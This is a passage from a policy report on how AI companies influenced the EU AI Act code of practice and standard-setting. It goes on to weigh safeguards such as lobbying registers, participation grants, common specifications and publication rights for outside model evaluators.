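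Corporate Europe Observatory says the code moved from obligations in its second draft to "reasonable efforts" in its third. This overstates the change, because the second draft already used such language. For datasets from other suppliers, that draft committed companies to "copyright due diligence" but asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances and check whether they were plausible. The third draft required companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

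The campaigners also contrast the second draft's ban on infringing uses of a model with the third draft's call for reasonable efforts to limit infringing output, but the two provisions cover different subjects. The ban was a clause for a company's terms of use and applied to its customers. A separate measure in the second draft covered output, and it already called only for "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing protected works.

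Some losses for authors remain. The second draft would have had companies check samples of publicly available datasets when they lacked assurances about them, and keep records of the checks. Torchio and Goodgeri note that the final code's data collection measures focus on web crawling and so miss other sources, such as material users post on a company's own platform.

### Requests that failed

Anyone who lobbies the German parliament or government has to register, and the register contains two unsigned papers on the code. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is about the second draft. Its file number suggests it was submitted on 31 March 2025, the same date as Google Germany's register entry about the code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). It may be Google's paper, but the matching date is weak evidence. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code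 of Practice* argues the case of companies that provide the most advanced models. Readers can use the two papers to trace several requests, including some that failed.

| Request | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden the risk of discrimination | CDT, on the first draft | The second draft kept the narrow wording |
| Move discrimination to the optional list | Google and Microsoft, on the second draft | The third draft did so, and the final code partly reversed it |
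| Drop numerical performance indicators | Unsigned paper on the second draft | The third draft dropped them |
| Make outside assessment voluntary | Both unsigned papers | The final code kept it as a requirement, with an exemption |
| Move manipulation to the optional list | Unsigned paper on the third draft | It stayed mandatory |
| Remove an early assessment of each model | Unsigned paper on the third draft | The final code removed it |

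Outside assessment also had supporters, including the Future of Life Institute (2025), whose entry in the register called for the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The final code requires this unless a new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The companies argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, and that there were few expert assessors. The first point is strong in law, but a requirement would help to end the shortage of assessors, since few people will train for the job if nobody has to hire them.

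Under the early assessment that the chairs removed, a company would have had to describe a model's expected abilities and risks to the Commission four weeks after notifying it of the model. According to the unsigned paper, training would usually still be under way at that point, so the description would be incomplete and misleading. Torchio and Goodgeri regret that regulators will now receive full reports only when a company releases a model, when it may be too late to prevent harm. The paper is probably right that an early report would be inaccurate, but a regulator could still use it to decide which models to watch. Torchio and Goodgeri also regret the removal of protections for whistleblowers.

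On the day the final code came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies, said that the code imposed a "disproportionate burden". CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy largely funded, thought that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Neither is neutral, but they agree that the code goes beyond what companies were doing. If they are right, critics could show at most weak capture, since the public would still be better off with the code than without it.

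The code could also let companies set the benchmark later. In the preamble to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that if a provider shows that a more efficient method gives equal or better results, that method merits "consideration for wider adoption". This is sensible engineering, but it also gives an advantage to companies that can afford to develop and test new methods.

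### Who met the chairs

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered among the almost 400 organisations that took part, but they had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 American companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

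Most of the other 350 organisations took part in large online meetings. They could submit questions in advance, vote for one another's questions and react with emojis, but could not switch on their own microphones. They also received drafts at short notice. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told participants that only minor changes were possible. An organisation with one person following the process would find this much harder than a company with a policy department.

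The Commission rejected the accusation of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that everyone had had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the Commission said that the chairs had considered feedback from providers "presented in dedicated workshops". It promised to share the minutes with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said that they never received them. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission again offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states, and said that the chairs planned to invite civil society and other industries to additional ones.

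Regnier could have made a better defence. Under the AI Act, the Commission may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society has a supporting role. Providers also have to carry out what the code requires, so the chairs needed to hear what was feasible. Other participants could reply in writing, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, called the arrangement a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. The failure to share minutes is harder to defend, since sharing them would have taken little effort and let others answer what the providers had said.

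The process seems to have become less open as it went on. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged in June that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. Experts in the working groups gave a similar account to Torchio and Goodgeri, who date the decline in transparency to around the third draft. The chairs cut the early assessment and the whistleblower protections after that, so outsiders know least about the period when some of the most important cuts were made.

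The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. Wavestone, which led the group, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which sells AI services with several model providers, had bought Intellera, the second member. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

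Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Much of the consultants' work was organising meetings, which gave them little chance to affect the text. Sources said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written submissions. That task matters more because a chair who reads a summary of several hundred submissions depends on the summariser's choice of what to leave out. Publishing the summaries alongside the submissions would let readers check whether the summaries were fair.

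### Did lobbying change the code?

The third draft's demotion of discrimination comes closer to meeting Carpenter's capture test than most of the other changes. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, which establishes a public interest in protecting them. The draft moved away from that interest, in the direction Google and Microsoft had asked for, and their papers show that they acted deliberately.

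It is less clear that the companies caused the change. Their papers went to member states, and nobody has shown that the chairs saw them, although the companies could have made the same argument in their workshops. The chairs gave a legal reason, which they could have found by reading the Act. Other participants may also have asked for the change. The submissions on the second draft would show how many did, and the workshop minutes would show whether the companies raised it in person.

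Companies also had power because the code is voluntary, and it would have been embarrassing if no large developer had signed it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative thought the chairs did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The US government added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter opposing the code.

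This threat had limits, because a company that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act. Most of the large Western providers signed, but Meta refused. If the chairs softened the code to win signatures, they might openly defend that choice, since a milder code that most developers follow could protect people better than a strict one that most ignore. No one outside the process can say how much the chairs gave up to win signatures.

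The Ombudsman is examining whether one clause of the code conflicts with the Act. The Act requires providers to keep information about the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly makes exceptions. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Commission answered that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). In February 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that legal position. The unsigned paper on the second draft had called the energy disclosures disproportionate, so a company may have wanted such exceptions. If the Commission is right about its powers, it could not correct a single clause that lobbying had weakened without rejecting the whole code.

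## Rules meant to limit industry influence, and whether they work

Advance registration of drug trials has the best evidence of any safeguard. Oostrom found that sponsors' own drugs had a smaller advantage once leading journals required registration. Nobody has comparable evidence for the rules on AI research and standards. Many of those rules are new or still proposals, so people have to judge them mostly by their design and by how similar rules have worked.

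### Disclosure and registration in research

Most scientific journals, and some AI conferences, ask authors to name their funders and declare competing interests. NeurIPS has asked for both since 2020. Editors rarely check the answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta had listed more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships on its research blog, but a publication database held only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is rough because some recipients may write many papers and others none. The researchers also found authors who named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests.

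They guess that most of these authors think their company ties are irrelevant, and do not accuse them of hiding anything. They want journals to ask about ties several times during publication, share a database of declared interests, and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose. Retraction seems too severe for a forgotten grant, because it would also withdraw results that may be sound. A published correction would inform readers just as well. Disclosure helps only readers who act on it, and in the experiments on funding labels only some doctors did.

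Registration makes it harder to drop unwelcome results, but it works less well for technology companies than for drug companies. A platform constantly collects data on its users, so it could look at the results before registering the study. Meta and its academic partners registered their research on the 2020 US election, but one of the papers listed about three dozen departures from the plan. It later emerged that Meta had run 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study without telling the reviewers. AI developers can similarly run many versions of a safety test in private and register the one their model passes.

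Bak-Coleman and colleagues would also require approval from an independent ethics board for any experiment on people that a company publishes. Journals often waive this requirement for companies. Together with registration, it would give outsiders some idea of how many studies companies begin but never publish. But a test that involves only a model has no human subjects, so the requirement would not cover most AI safety evaluations.

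### Lobbying registers and committee members

Companies that want to meet European commissioners or senior officials must join the EU's Transparency Register, and since 2025 Commission managers have had to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. Germany also makes lobbyists upload their main written submissions to officials. Because of this rule, outsiders could read the two unsigned papers on the EU's code of practice and trace the requests in them through later drafts. A register that listed only lobbying budgets would not have made this possible.

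Neither register covers standards committees. An engineer who proposes wording to JTC 21 is dealing with a private organisation, and CEN and CENELEC don't publish the engineer's employer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, publishes its drafts, mailing lists and minutes. Its drafts usually name the authors' employers, and companies still send their engineers despite this disclosure.

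The comparison is inexact because the Task Force gives its standards away and has no sales to protect. Data protection is also a fair objection for JTC 21's current members, who joined under a confidentiality rule, but new members could agree to publication when they join.

The European Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies. Its request for the AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. A future request could ask for a public breakdown of members by type of employer, in line with the European Ombudsman's suggestion that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open.

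### Grants for participation

The EU pays the four organisations that represent neglected groups in standard-setting. The Commission gave the Ombudsman their average yearly grants:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
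| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million, which covers standards on every subject as well as policy work and publicity. If one expert costs €120,000 a year, the whole sum would pay for 35 people to follow hundreds of committees. They would have to cover AI along with many other subjects, whereas Microsoft alone had four employees on the campaigners' list of JTC 21 members.

Larger grants between 2015 and 2023 let the four groups take part in more technical discussions. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that EU money covers most of the groups' current costs, but this does not show that they can keep up with companies or that their experts have changed the standards.

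The same evaluation lists remaining obstacles, including the length of the process, the governance of standards bodies, and a shortage of people with the right skills. The four groups also think uneven participation at national level weakens them in Europe. This may be the most serious problem, because national delegations hold the votes and the grants go to European organisations that cannot vote. Paying a consumer group to join the French or British committee, where civil society is weakest, might affect the outcome more than paying for another expert in Brussels.

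One objection is that groups funded by the Commission may hesitate to criticise it. There is little sign of this so far, and one such group, Small Business Standards, has publicly criticised the Commission's latest proposal.

### Common specifications

The Commission may write its own technical rules, called common specifications. They give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but are harder to set aside, because under the Act as Parliament passed it, a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

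Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use this power more. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose two tracks. Standards bodies would keep the work that mainly makes products compatible or sets minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over an open drafting process for standards that affect people whose interests conflict with the provider's, or whose protection is politically contested. Yeung says JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems are a good example of the second kind.

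The proposal addresses the complaint that private committees are settling questions of value, but someone would have to sort the standards into the two tracks, and Yeung and Shaw leave the criteria to further study. Many standards belong on both tracks. For example, a rule on what a hiring system must record looks technical, but it also determines what a rejected applicant can later prove.

Companies can also have close access to the drafters when drafting is public, as developers did through their separate workshops on the EU's code of practice. But the code's chairs published each draft, so critics could see what had changed and object, which they cannot do while JTC 21 is drafting. If common specifications were drafted this way, companies might have as much influence as they do now, but outsiders could detect it more easily.

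The Commission has been reluctant to write common specifications itself, although the missed deadlines would have allowed it to. It told the Ombudsman that it valued a process reflecting the consensus of industry and society. Its choice may have been sensible, because writing a full set of rules would take many more officials than reviewing somebody else's drafts. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns in *Common Specifications* that copyright questions remain unsettled, and that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform of standardisation could create fragmentation and uncertainty.

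### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026 as a new regulation on standards, mainly to speed up standard-setting. At a hearing in March, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the official in charge of standards policy called the revision a core element of the Commission's competitiveness plan. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European and national standards bodies would also have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission could make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and other organisations could contribute when a need was urgent or highly specialised.

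Faster work could help small participants, because the length of the process is one of the obstacles the Commission's evaluation identified. But the proposal would cut the average from six years to four, and if the number of meetings stayed the same, an organisation with one expert would have 50% more to attend each year.

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays in JTC 21 by postponing new AI projects that the Commission had not requested until the experts had dealt with public comments on the requested ones, as ETUC reported in its newsletter. Unlike the small drafting groups, this measure did not favour people whose employers could spare them from other work.

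The outside specifications could help large companies more. Many of the organisations that write them are consortia that companies pay to join, and the biggest contributors often get board seats. In AI, the obvious candidates for the Commission to cite include the agent protocols that Anthropic and Google wrote. If it cited a document like that, a company could gain a legal advantage from its own design without persuading any national delegation.

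Some of these organisations are also more open than CEN and CENELEC because open-source projects usually discuss their work in public. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and has had Google and IBM among its supporters, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Whether workers or consumers also benefit will depend on the conditions in the final law. If an outside organisation had to admit ANEC and ETUC before the Commission could cite its text, the new route could widen participation. Without such a condition, companies could use the route to avoid the groups that the EU pays to take part.

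In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards and two other business groups welcomed the prospect of earlier legal certainty, but they read the proposed regulation as limiting their role to standards that the Commission has requested. In AI this would be a serious loss, because much of the European work starts from international drafts that the Commission never requested, and early authors have the most influence over those drafts. In December the three groups again called for stronger representation, this time in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

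They also worry about free access. Following the Court of Justice's ruling on access to harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024), the proposal would put standards that support EU law in free public repositories. This would help anyone who has to follow them, but standards bodies get part of their income from sales. If the EU does not replace that income, they may cut support for small firms' experts or depend more on fees from their larger members. Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal before it becomes law.

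### Keeping the industry at a distance

The World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty is much stricter. Article 5.3 commits governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. In 2008 the parties agreed guidelines based on the premise that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. Under these guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and do so openly. Governments should also refuse any voluntary code that companies offer in place of law.

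Governments have followed the guidelines unevenly. In 2023 Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, found maladministration because the European Commission had not applied its transparency rules on tobacco lobbying across all its departments.

If governments treated AI companies the way tobacco-control rules treat cigarette makers, the companies could not sit on JTC 21, and the White House could not have accepted an accord under which six of them write their own minimum standards. There are two reasons not to copy the tobacco rules outright. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas many AI systems are useful, and their makers often want them to be reliable for the same reasons the public does. Regulators also need information from AI companies, because a health ministry can test a cigarette without the manufacturer's help, but an AI regulator has to ask the developer for its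 records.

A regulator that depends on a company for facts can still keep the company out of the decision, as the Commission did when it assessed the draft AI standards without the consultancy EY. A legal power to demand records would also help, because officials would not need to stay on good terms with a company to get them.

The tobacco model's rules on officials' own interests would also transfer easily, and the EU already has some rules of this kind. Four civil society organisations have complained that the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI involved a conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The allegation may be wrong, but the rules exist to check appointments like this one.

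### Publication rights for outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than other outsiders, but the company may control what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access like that of its own employees. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

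| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Decision to publish | METR's, with no company veto | The assessor's |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms look stronger on paper. Nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI's right to redact could cover a lot. Delays also matter because developers release new models every few months, so a late report may describe one that customers no longer use. But OpenAI can only request a delay, and its terms apply to four organisations. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

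Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so its staff have a reason to avoid a dispute that might end the arrangement, even if nobody mentions that risk.

These agreements are too new for anyone to know their effect. Evaluators could make them easier to judge by stating in each report how much the company removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions. Companies could still protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but readers would know when a redaction had weakened a finding.

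### Public money and public experts

Public funding is meant to give researchers an alternative to company money, but companies supply part of it. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot scheme in 2024 to give academics computing power for AI, with contributors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund in 2025 for research on controlling advanced AI, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. These contributions make the schemes larger and do little harm if the public body alone chooses the projects.

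A public funder that simply rewards productive researchers can reinforce the industry's choices, as in Holman and Bruner's simulations. It could avoid this by reserving money for subjects that companies neglect, such as the effects of chatbots on medical decisions or misinformation. The drawback is that officials would then choose the subjects, and they have their own preferences.

Grants don't give researchers access to company data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues praise the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. This access covers a chatbot only if the service counts as one of those. The companies also prepare the data, so researchers could receive an incomplete set, as they did from Meta.

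The Commission's work on AI standards is better evidence of what public expertise can achieve. When it relied on outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, it often discovered problems only after the drafters had finished, and had to reject the text or send it back. For AI, its own officials attend the committee's meetings and can raise problems earlier. They also knew enough to decide that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. The standards were still late, but without that expertise the companies' preferred text might have passed more easily.

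Governments have to compete with AI companies for people with technical expertise in AI, and often hire them from those companies. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a ministry brings knowledge that the ministry could hardly get otherwise, but probably also the company's view of which risks deserve attention. Kwak's theory of cultural capture suggests that a public salary would not change that view. Hiring some people who have studied how AI affects job applicants or patients would at least ensure that officials heard a different view.
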